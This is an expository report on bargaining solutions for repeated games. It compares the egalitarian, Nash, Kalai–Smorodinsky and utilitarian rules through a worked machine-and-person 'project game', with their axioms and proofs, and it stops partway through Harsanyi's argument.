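# Choosing a cooperative target in repeated games: egalitarian, Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and utilitarian bargaining solutions

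## Why a cooperative agent has to choose among many outcomes

A repeated game models parties who face the same decision together many times and remember what happened before. Game theorists use it to study firms that set prices against each other every month, countries that share a fishery, and artificial agents that work alongside people. Cooperation that would collapse in a single meeting can hold when the parties expect to meet again. Usually many ways of cooperating would hold, and the parties disagree about which is best. Bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash formalized in 1950, studies how to choose one division of a joint surplus from many. An agent that expects to meet the same partner many times needs both theories, because it has to decide which of the lasting patterns of joint play to propose.

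### Repeated games and average payoffs

In each round of a two-player repeated game, both players choose an action at the same time, then see each other's choice and each receive a payoff. A pair of choices is a *joint action*. A strategy for the whole game is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history so far, so a player can respond to what its partner did in earlier rounds.

This report uses one small example throughout, the *project game*. In each round, a machine and a person each name one of three projects, A, B or C, or refuse to work. If they name the same project, they carry it out and each receives a payoff. Otherwise both get nothing.

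| What happens in the round | Machine's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both name A | 40 | 0 |
| Both name B | 27 | 11 |
| Both name C | 0 | 20 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are not money. They are utilities, numbers that represent how much each side values the result.

For a game that goes on indefinitely, we also need a way to turn an endless stream of payoffs into one number. The simplest is the long-run average. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, take the average over the first T rounds and let T grow without limit. If the averages never settle, the payoff is the lowest level to which they keep returning, so it always exists. No finite stretch of rounds affects this payoff. A player who earns nothing for a thousand rounds and 11 in every round afterwards has an average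 payoff of 11.

Averaging payoffs over many rounds also lets the players reach mixtures of outcomes. If the machine and the person name B in odd rounds and C in even rounds, the machine averages 13.5 and the person 15.5, a pair of payoffs that no single round gives. If they name B in five rounds out of every nine and C in the other four, each averages 15. Dargaj and Simonsen point out that any pair of average payoffs is a combination of the one-round payoffs, weighted by how often the players use each joint action.

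The *payoff region* is the set of all pairs that the two players can reach in this way. It is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008) explain in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* that this is because players who can reach two outcomes can also reach any point between them by alternating over successive rounds. In the project game, the region is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (0, 20), (27, 11) and (40, 0), where the machine's payoff comes first.

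In much of that figure, for instance at (10, 5), both players could do better. The *frontier* consists of the points at which neither player can gain without the other losing, and in the project game it runs from C through B to A. From C to B, the person gives up one unit for every three the machine gains. From B to A, the exchange is much less favourable, with the person giving up 11 units for the machine to gain 13.

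### Security values and the folk theorem

A player's *security value* is the average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the project game it is 0 for both sides, because no payoff is below 0 and either side can hold the other to 0 by refusing in every round.

In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, a player must choose at random to secure its value, because a partner can beat any predictable choice. When players may randomise, the most a player can guarantee itself in any two-player game equals the amount to which a hostile partner can hold it down. Munoz de Cote and Littman therefore pair each player's *defensive* strategy, which secures this value, with the partner's *attack* strategy, which prevents the player from getting more.

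Attack strategies make cooperation stable. This result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. Andersen and Conitzer (2013), in *Fast Equilibrium Computation for Infinitely Repeated Games*, state it for average payoffs. If the players can reach a pair of payoffs by mixing joint actions, and the pair gives each player at least its security value, then it is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

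Because the players can reach the pair, some sequence of joint actions produces it. In the proof, each player follows that sequence as long as its partner does, and switches permanently to the attack strategy if the partner departs. A player who departs may do well in that round, but one round does not affect an average over infinitely many. From then on it earns at most its security value, which is no more than it would have earned by staying with the sequence.

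*A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2020) gives a game in which the threat is needed to sustain cooperation. Two players each cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation pays 0.8 each and mutual defection 0.3 each. If only the second player defects, the payoffs are 0.1 and 1.8; if only the first defects, they are 1.8 and 0. Each player's security value is 0.3. The players can do better than steady cooperation by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates. If the second player defects in 18 rounds for every 17 in which the first does, each averages a little over 0.92. In every round, the player whose turn it is to cooperate could get 0.3 immediately by defecting, but is deterred by the prospect of earning only 0.3 in all later rounds.

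Endless punishment usually hurts the punisher as well, so players may doubt the threat. But Dargaj and Simonsen restate a result of Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley that players can sustain every pair of payoffs that meets the two conditions even if their strategies have to form an equilibrium after every possible history. This includes histories in which someone has already broken the agreement. Andersen and Conitzer observe that the punishment need only be severe enough to make a player regret deviating, and they build a fast algorithm on that observation.

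The assumption of endless patience is more of a limitation, because people care more about this week than about next year. The standard way to model impatience is *discounting*, which makes a payoff count for less the later it comes. The folk theorem still holds when players are slightly impatient, and *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (2023) gives the original theorem for players with sufficiently little discounting. But with discounting, the order of play matters. As *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) explains, a sequence can have an acceptable value overall and still reach a point where the remainder is worth less to one player than its security value, so that player would walk away. This cannot happen in the project game, because none of its payoffs falls below either side's security value.

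The project game is easy to stabilise in another respect. Once both sides expect a match on some project, neither can gain in that round by naming another or refusing, since a mismatch yields 0. A schedule of matches is therefore an equilibrium without threats. Enforcement requires only that each side gets more than its security value, so that it loses something if it stops taking part.

### Why stability does not settle the target

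In the project game, every point inside the payoff region passes this test, and so does every point on the frontier except its two ends. The ends are borderline because the person gets exactly 0 at A and the machine gets exactly 0 at C. Andersen and Conitzer's version of the theorem includes such points because it requires *at least* the security value, while Munoz de Cote and Littman's version excludes them because it requires *more*. Under the weaker condition, even permanent refusal by both sides is an equilibrium, since neither side can do better by changing only its own behavior.

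Finding an equilibrium is not difficult. Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into an efficient procedure for two-player games with average payoffs. But the theorem gives no way to choose between the equilibria. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls this a weak point, because something else has to select a specific outcome.

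An obvious remedy is to require efficiency too. Tossou and colleagues start from an earlier criterion of this kind, under which two copies of the same learning algorithm should reach an outcome that is on the frontier and gives each at least its security value. They object that infinitely many outcomes may still meet this criterion, and ask which one an agent should aim for and why. In the project game, the criterion rules out inefficient outcomes but allows the whole frontier, from (0, 20) to (40, 0). Along the frontier, the machine and the person prefer to move in opposite directions.

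Baumann (2022) argues in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that when two agents can divide a surplus in many ways, it is not obvious which action is the cooperative one, although much of the work on social dilemmas assumes it is. If a machine insists on B and a person insists on C, each is proposing a cooperative outcome, but they get nothing as long as both insist.

### The bargaining problem and four rules

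Bargaining theory treats this choice as a two-player *bargaining problem*, which consists of a set of payoff pairs the players could agree on and a *disagreement point*, the pair of payoffs they get if they do not agree. In a repeated game, the set is the payoff region. Munoz de Cote and Littman and Tossou and colleagues use the two security values as the disagreement point, which gives (0, 0) in the project game. Other disagreement points, such as the payoffs the pair would drift into without an agreement, can change which outcome a solution selects. A solution is a rule that selects one pair from the set. For an agent that adopts the rule, this pair is the *target outcome*, the long-run average payoffs that it proposes and then tries to sustain.

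The rules are easiest to write in terms of gains. A player's *gain* at an outcome is its payoff there minus its payoff at the disagreement point. Its *ideal gain* is the most it could gain at any outcome that leaves the other player no worse off than at the disagreement point. The machine's gain is g₁ and the person's is g₂. Their ideal gains are G₁ and G₂, which are 40 and 20 in the project game. Four rules dominate the literature.

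| Rule | Formula | Target in the project game (machine, person) |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | make the smaller of g₁ and g₂ as large as possible | (15, 15) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the frontier point where g₁/G₁ = g₂/G₂ | (24, 12) |
| Nash | make g₁ × g₂ as large as possible | (27, 11) |
| Utilitarian | make g₁ + g₂ as large as possible | (40, 0) |

The egalitarian rule gives both sides the same gain wherever the frontier allows it, as it does here. Kalai–Smorodinsky, named after the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, gives each side the same *fraction* of its ideal gain. At (24, 12) both get 60 per cent of the most they could have hoped for. Nash's rule lands exactly on project B, with a product of 297, so the pair would simply name B in every round. (The Nash bargaining solution is a different idea from the Nash equilibrium, although both come from the same man. Every target in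 the table except the utilitarian one gives both sides more than their security values, and so passes even the stricter version of the folk theorem.)

Unlike the other three targets, the utilitarian target can leave a player worse off than disagreement would, and Baumann notes that theorists do not usually count it as a bargaining solution for this reason. In the game from Tossou and colleagues, the largest total is 1.9, which occurs when only the second player defects. The first player then gets 0.1, but could have secured 0.3 alone. In the project game, the utilitarian target leaves the person no better or worse off than disagreement would, since the person gets nothing from project A and loses nothing by refusing it.

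Moving from the egalitarian target to the Nash target lowers the person's payoff by 4 units and raises the machine's by 12. Moving from there to the utilitarian target reduces the person's payoff from 11 units to zero and raises the total by only 2. People disagree about whether such totals mean anything, because adding the payoffs requires comparing a unit of the machine's payoff with a unit of the person's.

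All four calculations also depend on the person's payoffs, which a real machine would have to guess. The person might accept any target that is better for them than refusing, but might also find some of those targets insulting. The machine still has to decide which of the four it should propose.

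## Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky: solutions that ignore payoff units

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, unlike the other two, do not need to compare a unit of the machine's payoff with a unit of the person's. If the person's payoff from every project doubled, the Nash rule would still recommend B in every round of the project game, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would still recommend B in eight rounds out of nine and C in the ninth. Their inventors made this property one of the four requirements from which each rule follows. The two lists differ in one requirement, which determines whether the machine proposes (27, 11) or (24, 12).

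Nash (1950) introduced the axiomatic approach to bargaining in *The Bargaining Problem*. He asked how much each of two people should expect to gain from an opportunity to cooperate. He listed properties that any reasonable answer should have, now called *axioms*, and proved that only one rule has all of them, without modeling the haggling itself. He assumed that both people are highly rational, bargain equally well, and fully know each other's tastes. A machine with a new partner does not fully know that partner's tastes, but it helps to see first what the rules recommend when both sides have this knowledge.

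How convincing an axiom is depends on the purpose of the bargaining rule. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that a rule may describe what negotiators will agree on, which is how Nash understood his own, or recommend an agreement as an arbitrator would. A machine that proposes a target is much like an arbitrator, except that it is also one of the parties.

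### Nash's four axioms

*Efficiency* means the target lies on the frontier. Each side wants as much as it can get, so they should not settle on a point if another is better for both.

*Symmetry* requires both players to gain the same amount when swapping them changes neither the region nor the disagreement point. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.

A person's utility numbers represent their preferences among outcomes and among lotteries over outcomes. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive number and adding a constant leaves those preferences unchanged, so the choice of scale is arbitrary and should not affect what the parties do. This is the reason for *invariance to rescaling*. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, compare it to dividing a cake, where the shares should not change because one person starts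 weighing in pounds instead of kilograms.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that if a rule selects a target from some region, and the region then shrinks but still contains that target, the rule selects the same target again. Kıbrıs calls the axiom *contraction independence*, a more neutral name, since theorists disagree about whether the lost options are irrelevant.

### Why only the largest product satisfies all four

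The Nash rule selects the point with the largest product of gains. In the project game, if x is the machine's payoff, the person's payoff on the frontier from C to B is 20 − x/3. The product x(20 − x/3) would peak at x = 30, but this stretch ends at x = 27, so the product rises all the way to B. From B to A the person's payoff is 11(40 − x)/13. The product would then peak at x = 20, before this stretch begins, so it falls all the way from B to A. The maximum is therefore at B, where the product is 27 × 11 = 297.

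The Nash solution, which picks the point with the largest product of the players' gains, satisfies the four axioms. It is efficient because any point that was better for both players would have a larger product. Rescaling a player's payoffs multiplies every product by the same positive number, so the same point is still the best. In a symmetric region, the mirror image of the best point has the same product. Since a convex region has only one best point, the two must be the same point, which gives both players equal gains. Removing other points from a region doesn't change which point is best.

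The harder half of the proof shows that no other rule satisfies the four axioms. We apply an arbitrary rule that satisfies them to the project game.

1. Divide the machine's payoffs by 27 and the person's by 11. B moves to (1, 1), A to about (1.48, 0) and C to about (0, 1.82). By invariance, the rule must select the same outcome as before, only written in new units.
2. In the new units, no point in the region has payoffs that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did. The region is convex, so it would contain the whole line from (1, 1) to that point. A short step along this line would raise the sum above 2 and the product above 1. But 1 is the largest product in the region.
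3. Draw a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). By step 2 it contains the whole rescaled game. The triangle is symmetric, so the rule must select a point on it with equal payoffs, and efficiency puts that point on the sloping side. The only such point is (1, 1).
4. Now remove everything in the triangle that is not in the rescaled game. The point (1, 1) survives, so by independence the rule must still select it. In the original units, that is B.

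The same steps work for any convex region in which both sides can gain. If some payoffs fall below the disagreement point, the proof needs a larger symmetric shape. Nash used a square with one side on the line where the payoffs add up to 2.

Nash's example has two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter nine objects but have no money. The product of their utility gains is largest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, but this does not mean that Bill did better, because the units of their utility scales cannot be compared. When the parties can pay each other in money and each values it in proportion to the amount, Nash's solution gives them equal money profits.

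Without the symmetry axiom, the other three allow a family of weighted rules. Kıbrıs describes them as maximizing g₁ᵖ × g₂¹⁻ᵖ, where p represents the first player's bargaining power. In the project game, B remains the target for any weight on the machine's gain between 0.45 and 0.675, so moderate differences in power would not change the machine's proposal.

### Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement

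Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, also derive a single solution from four axioms. They keep efficiency, symmetry and invariance to rescaling, but replace independence with *individual monotonicity*. This axiom applies when the region grows so that the partner's ideal gain stays the same and, at every payoff the partner might receive, the most the player can get is at least as high as before. The player's payoff at the target must then not fall.

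The resulting rule picks the last point of the region on the straight line from the disagreement point to the *ideal point*, where both players would get their ideal gains at once. In the project game the ideal point is (40, 20), far outside the region, because no schedule gives both sides their favourite project all the time. The line is y = x/2, which meets the stretch from C to B where 20 − x/3 = x/2, so x = 24 and y = 12. Kıbrıs notes that Howard Raiffa proposed this rule in 1953, more than twenty years before Kalai and Smorodinsky derived it from axioms.

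The axioms allow only this point. If we divide the machine's payoffs by 40 and the person's by 20, the ideal point becomes (1, 1), A becomes (1, 0), C becomes (0, 1) and the proposed target becomes (0.6, 0.6). The smaller game with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.6) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry together select (0.6, 0.6). The full game contains this smaller one and has the same ideal gains, so by monotonicity neither player may receive less than 0.6 in the full game. Because (0.6, 0.6) is on the frontier, any other point gives one of them less, so the rule must select it.

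The Kalai–Smorodinsky proof starts with a symmetric shape inside the region and expands it to the full region, whereas Nash's proof starts with a larger symmetric shape containing the region and cuts it down. Because the expansion leaves both players' ideal gains unchanged, the theorem needs monotonicity only for expansions of this kind, an observation Kıbrıs credits to Alvin Roth.

### How the two axioms act on the project game

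Small changes to the projects show what each axiom does. All of the targets below follow from the same calculations as before.

| Version of the game | Nash target | Kalai–Smorodinsky target |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (27, 11) | (24, 12) |
| C pays the person 14 instead of 20 | (27, 11) | about (28.3, 9.9) |
| A pays the machine 30 instead of 40 | (27, 11) | about (20, 13.3) |
| New project D pays (36, 8) | (30, 10) | (24, 12) |

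If C's payoff to the person fell to 14, the Nash target would stay at B, and the pair would still never play C. The target stays at B as long as C gives the person no more than 22 and A gives the machine no more than 54. These limits are the corners of the triangle in Nash's proof, written in the original units. Changes to the region inside the triangle do not move the target, provided B is still available.

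The Kalai–Smorodinsky target moves because the person's ideal gain has dropped from 20 to 14. The line from the disagreement point is now flatter and leaves the region at a point between B and A, so the pair would work on A in about one round in ten and on B in the others. Each side receives about 71 per cent of its ideal gain. The move lowers the person's payoff by about 2 units and raises the machine's by about 4.

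This change does not strictly violate independence, because the old target of (24, 12) used C in one round out of nine and is no longer available. Lowering the machine's payoff for A to 30 does violate it. The old target never used A and is still available, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to (20, 13.3) because the machine's share shrinks when its best possible payoff falls.

Adding project D has opposite effects on the two rules. D lies on the extension of the line from C to B, slightly outside Nash's triangle, so the frontier now runs straight from C to D before it drops to A. The largest product is now 30 × 10 = 300, which the pair can reach by choosing D in one round out of three and B in the other two. The person's Nash target falls from 11 to 10, even though every earlier option remains and the person's prospects have improved. When the machine receives 36, for instance, the most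 the person can get has risen from about 3.4 to 8. The drop in the person's target violates individual monotonicity. Kapeller and Steinerberger give a similar example, in which enlarging the region lowers one player's Nash payoff from 0.7 to 0.65.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky target stays at (24, 12) because the new project doesn't change either player's ideal gain or the part of the frontier that the line crosses.

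### At least half of the ideal gain

Despite these differences, both rules always give each player at least half of its ideal gain. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, calls this property *midpoint domination* and traces it to Joel Sobel, who proved in 1981 that the Nash rule has it.

In the project game, half of the ideal gains is (20, 10). The machine and the person can reach this point without any theory of bargaining by taking turns to choose their favourite project, A in odd rounds and C in even ones. A player who receives less than half of their ideal gain would do better by taking turns, so they have an obvious complaint.

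The Kalai–Smorodinsky target meets the guarantee because the point halfway along the line to the ideal point is inside the region, and the rule goes at least that far. The Nash target meets it because, in the rescaled units, the triangle limits each player's gain to 2 and the target gives each of them 1.

The other two rules don't guarantee this. The egalitarian target gives the machine 15, less than the 20 it would get by taking turns. The utilitarian target gives the person nothing, so the person would also do better by taking turns.

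The guarantee also gives a shorter way to derive the Nash rule. Rachmilevitch reports that Hervé Moulin proved in 1983 that the Nash rule is the only one that satisfies both midpoint domination and independence. In the project game, the enclosing triangle has corners (0, 0), (54, 0) and (0, 22), so the ideal gains are 54 and 22, and only (27, 11) gives both players at least half of theirs. By independence, this point is also the solution for the smaller region. The argument does not need efficiency, symmetry or rescaling as separate assumptions. Anyone who considers turn-taking a fair minimum and accepts independence must therefore accept the Nash target.

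### The dispute over independence

Most of the disagreement over the two rules concerns the fourth axiom, independence. Kapeller and Steinerberger regard the first three as exceedingly natural and say they have gone essentially unchallenged. Critics have attacked independence at least since R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 book.

Nash defended independence of irrelevant alternatives with a thought experiment. If two rational people would agree that an outcome is fair given a large set of possible bargains, they should be willing to promise each other not to try for certain other bargains, as long as the fair one remains possible. They lose nothing by promising this, since they did not want those bargains anyway. The promise reduces their problem to the smaller set, so the fair outcome of that set must be the same.

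This is persuasive if the parties have already settled on the outcome, but the excluded options may have helped them settle on it. Compared with their best case, the person gives up 9 units by accepting B when C gives them 20, but only 3 when C gives them 14. The machine gives up 13 units from its best case either way. Someone who thinks a fair compromise should reflect what each side concedes will want the target to change with C. Rachmilevitch similarly describes the typical criticism as being that the solution could, or even should, depend on the shape of the region.

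A defender of the Nash rule can reply that C leaves the machine with nothing, so the machine would have no reason to agree to it every round. A person who insists on C will not get it, and raising its value from 14 to 20 does not make the request more credible. This reply works best if the rule is meant to predict the result of negotiation, since certain bargaining procedures between self-interested parties do lead to the Nash target. It is weaker if the rule is a recommendation about fairness, because a sacrifice can matter morally even when it gives no one leverage.

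The Nash rule may be popular more for its convenience than for its axioms. Kapeller and Steinerberger quote the economist William Thomson's view that the profession probably adopted it because it is easy to calculate. That is a poor reason to call an outcome fair, but a machine also has practical reasons to value independence of irrelevant alternatives. It can find the Nash target without knowing the exact payoffs of outcomes that nobody will play. If it wrongly believes that C gives the person 14 when C actually gives 20, its Nash proposal is still correct, but its Kalai–Smorodinsky proposal leaves the person about 2 units per round worse off.

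### The dispute over monotonicity

Individual monotonicity is intuitively appealing because a person who makes a new project possible by learning a skill should not end up worse off in the partnership as a result. Under the Nash rule, the person in the project game would have a reason to hide project D.

But monotonicity protects the person only when the machine's ideal gain does not change. If A's payment to the machine rises from 30 to 40, no option becomes worse for either player, yet the Kalai–Smorodinsky target moves from (20, 13.3) to (24, 12), so the person's gain falls from 13.3 to 12. Kıbrıs notes that the rule fails *strong monotonicity*, the requirement that no expansion of the region harms either player, because it is sensitive to changes in the ideal gains. The egalitarian rule satisfies strong monotonicity but depends on payoff units.

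The same example shows a second weakness of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Project A leaves the person with nothing, and the pair never plays it under either target, yet the machine's share increases when A becomes more valuable to the machine. The machine would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much it values A. Under the Nash rule, exaggerating would have no effect until the claimed value exceeded 54.

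Kapeller and Steinerberger give an example where the Nash rule looks one-sided. The first player can receive at most 1, and the second can receive at most 1 − x/2 when the first receives x. The disagreement point is (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is (1, 0.5), which gives the first player all of its ideal gain and the second only half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (0.73, 0.63), which gives each player two thirds of its ideal gain.

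They then ask whether players would accept these outcomes if they could take small disputes to a court that decides at random. Each appeal moves the disagreement point a tiny distance in a random direction. In the example, the second player expects to gain from an appeal under both rules, so neither removes the incentive to appeal. The expected gain is proportional to the size of the move under Nash and to its square under Kalai–Smorodinsky, which is much smaller for tiny moves. However, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution seems always to be better for both players than the one allocation that does remove the incentive, and the two authors count this in its favour. How much weight this deserves depends on whether a partner has anything like a free and random court to turn to, which a person working with a machine usually does not.

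No rule can satisfy both disputed axioms as well as efficiency, symmetry and invariance, because adding each axiom to those three leads to a different solution. Rachmilevitch suggests a compromise in which each player receives at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. In the project game these minimums are (24, 11), which leaves only the stretch of frontier between the two solutions, where the person's payoff varies by 1 unit and the machine's by 3. In this game, the choice between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky matters far less than the choice between them and the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions.

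### Weaker and stronger versions of the shared axioms

The three axioms that both rules share have caused less dispute, and efficiency is almost dispensable. According to *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014), Roth showed in 1977 that the Nash theorem still holds if one replaces efficiency with the requirement that both players gain something. In 1979 he weakened the requirement further, so that neither player may lose. The only other rule that then qualifies is the one that always selects the disagreement point. The 2014 paper derives analogous results for Kalai–Smorodinsky. Readers who doubt that real negotiators always reach the frontier can therefore accept either theorem under these weaker assumptions.

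Invariance to rescaling covers only multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two agents who must agree on a number x between 0 and 1. Their costs are x² and (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 if they fail to agree. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both select x = 0.5. Squaring the first agent's costs does not change how it ranks the numbers, but it moves the Nash target to about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky target to about 0.62, closer to the second agent's favourite, x = 1.

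This doesn't violate the axiom, because squaring changes how the first agent values mixtures of outcomes, and a repeated game consists of such mixtures. But it means that a machine needs more than its partner's ranking of the projects to apply either rule.

### Three or more players

The Nash rule extends to larger groups by maximizing the product of everyone's gains, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is harder to extend. Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, showed that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is not always efficient with three or more players, and that no efficient solution can have the other properties that uniquely identify it for two players.

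With three players, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can select an inefficient outcome. Suppose the players can choose between two projects, one giving (1, 0, 1) and the other (0, 1, 1), or do nothing and receive (0, 0, 0). The most any player can gain is 1, so the rule requires equal gains for all. But the third player always gains as much as the other two combined, so the three gains can be equal only if they are all 0. The rule therefore selects doing nothing, although alternating between the projects would give (0.5, 0.5, 1). If the third player can throw away part of its payoff, the rule selects (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which wastes half of the third player's gain. The Nash rule selects (0.5, 0.5, 1).

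*The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions* (Ginés-Vilar and García-Segarra, 2015) strengthened Roth's result. Some theorists keep the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule for larger groups by limiting it to games where this problem cannot arise. The problem matters for a machine that works with a household or a team, but not for one that serves a single person.

Larger groups also cause problems for the Nash rule. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies how a large group of agents who cannot communicate might settle on a compromise. He reviews both rules and concludes that the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an outcome that parties choose because they expect others to choose it too. But he shows that it can be unstable against coalitions, because some players may do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

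## Egalitarian and utilitarian: solutions that compare payoffs between people

The egalitarian and utilitarian rules require comparing payoff units between players, which the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules avoid. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a disagreement in bargaining theory over what payoff numbers mean. On one view, they only represent each player's preferences, so their sizes can't be compared between players. On the other, they measure something concrete, such as how much each player would be willing to pay. Equalizing gains or maximizing the total makes sense only on the second view.

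If one unit of payoff counts the same for both players in the project game, the egalitarian solution is (15, 15) and the utilitarian solution is (40, 0). These two are the furthest apart of the four solutions.

### Equal gains and Kalai's theorem

On the stretch of frontier from C to B, the machine gets x and the person gets 20 − x/3. These payoffs are equal when x = 15, which is less than the 27 the machine gets at B, so (15, 15) lies on this stretch.

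When a partnership gains new options, the egalitarian target never gives either side less than before. This property is called strong monotonicity, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both lack it. If project A gave the machine 100 instead of 40, the pair could mix C and A so that each side received about 16.7. The person would benefit even though A gives them nothing. The other two rules would both select (50, 10), which is worse for the person than what they recommended before. The egalitarian rule also spreads losses across both sides. If C gave the person only 14, each side's egalitarian payoff would drop to 12.6, whereas the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give the machine more than before.

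Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that monotonicity almost implies this kind of rule. A simple version of the argument assumes strong monotonicity, symmetry and weak efficiency, which means that no available outcome is better for both players than the target. The project game's region contains the square with corners (0, 0), (15, 0), (15, 15) and (0, 15). The square is symmetric, so the rule must select equal gains there, and weak efficiency leaves only (15, 15). By strong monotonicity, adding the rest of the region cannot leave either player with less than 15. Since (15, 15) is on the frontier, every other point gives one of them less, so the rule must also select (15, 15) in the full game. The argument does not involve rescaling, and a rule unaffected by changes in payoff units could not meet all three conditions.

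Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, states Kalai's theorem in a version that Roth later improved. This version does not assume symmetry. It combines independence of irrelevant alternatives with the individual monotonicity axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky used, and adds three milder conditions:

- multiplying both players' payoffs by the same number multiplies the target by that number;
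- both players gain something;
- a small change in the region moves the target only a little.

The rules that satisfy all five are the *proportional* rules. Each fixes a ratio between the two gains and increases both in that ratio until they reach the region's boundary. The egalitarian rule uses a ratio of 1 to 1 and is the only proportional rule that satisfies symmetry.

A ratio of 2 to 1 in the machine's favour gives (24, 12) in the project game, the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky target. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule recalculates the ratio from the ideal gains in each game, while a proportional rule would keep it at 2 to 1 whatever the projects were. Fixing the ratio at 2 to 1 compares payoffs between people, because it treats two units for the machine as worth one for the person. Kalai's theorem requires the ratio to stay the same across games but does not determine its value.

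Proportional rules also let a partnership grow in stages. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) restates a condition from Kalai's paper under which players can first solve a small problem contained in a larger one, then use its solution as the disagreement point for the rest. Suppose the machine and the person know only projects A and C at first. Equal gains give them 13.3 each. When they discover B, they share the further improvement equally and get 15 each, the same as if they had known about B from the start.

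Under the Nash rule, the first agreement would be (20, 10), and bargaining from there would lead to (25, 11.7) instead of (27, 11). The person would therefore want to settle A and C before mentioning B, and the machine would want the opposite. A pair that discovers its joint options over many rounds has some reason to prefer a rule that removes this dispute.

### When the equal-gain line misses the frontier

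Equal gains and efficiency can conflict. Suppose the pair has three projects, with payoffs listed for the machine first and the person second. E gives (5, 5), F gives (12, 5) and G gives (20, 4), and anything else gives both of them nothing. The best outcome with equal gains is E, but F gives the machine 7 more units without reducing the person's payoff. The frontier runs from F to G, and the line of equal gains does not meet it. Without E, the only outcome with exactly equal gains would be for both sides to refuse forever.

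The *maximin* rule, which makes the smaller gain as large as possible, avoids the worst of this. Without project E, it selects F. With E available, maximin ranks E, F and every mixture of the two equally, because the smaller gain is 5 in each case. *Leximin* breaks the tie by choosing, among the outcomes that maximise the smaller gain, the one with the largest gain for the better-off player, so it selects F. In *Long-term Fairness with Bounded Worst-case Losses*, Balan, Richards and Luke (2008) use leximin partly because a leximin target is always efficient.

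The two versions rarely differ. Tossou and colleagues define their egalitarian target by leximin and prove that it gives both players equal gains unless one of them already receives its ideal gain. In the example, the person can never get more than 5, so the machine could not help them further by giving up some of its own payoff.

Leximin achieves full efficiency by giving up strong monotonicity and continuity. If a project H with payoffs (5.1, 5.1) is added, the smaller gain rises from 5 to 5.1, so leximin switches from F to H. The person gains 0.1 and the machine's payoff drops from 12 to 5.1, although the pair has lost no options. Tossou and colleagues give monotonicity as one of their reasons for preferring the egalitarian target, but the leximin version violates it in cases like this one. Such jumps also make the target hard to learn from noisy rewards.

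Plain maximin has no such jump, since its equal-gain version moves only from (5, 5) to (5.1, 5.1), but it may select E when F is available. For a machine working with one person, leximin seems the better choice, because it is hard to justify refusing a benefit that leaves the partner no worse off. But the example with H shows that, under the egalitarian idea, no loss to the better-off player is too large if it brings any benefit to the other.

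In a repeated game, equality applies to long-run average payoffs. Balan and colleagues describe two professors who must teach an easy class and a hard class every semester. If one takes the easy class and the other takes the hard class, their rewards are 10 and 0. If they teach both classes together, each gets only 1. Requiring equal rewards every semester would have them teach together forever, whereas taking turns gives each an average of 5.

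### Harsanyi's argument for the sum, and Rawls's alternative

Baumann notes that defenders of the utilitarian rule derive it on grounds other than the usual bargaining axioms. The best-known derivation is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, about an impartial adviser who ranks outcomes for both parties. Its two main assumptions are that the adviser, like each party, ranks lotteries by their expected value on some scale, and that the adviser is indifferent between two prospects whenever both parties are.

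The project game shows how these assumptions lead to a sum. By the second assumption, the adviser's score for a prospect can depend only on the two payoffs. A coin toss between always playing A and always playing C has expected payoffs of 20 for the machine and 10 for the person. Alternating between A and C gives the same payoffs for certain, so both parties are indifferent between the toss and the alternation, and the adviser must be too. The adviser's score for the toss is halfway between the scores for A and C, so the score for the alternation must be as well. The same argument applies to any two outcomes, so the point halfway between them must have a score halfway between theirs. The score must therefore be a constant times the machine's payoff plus a constant times the person's.

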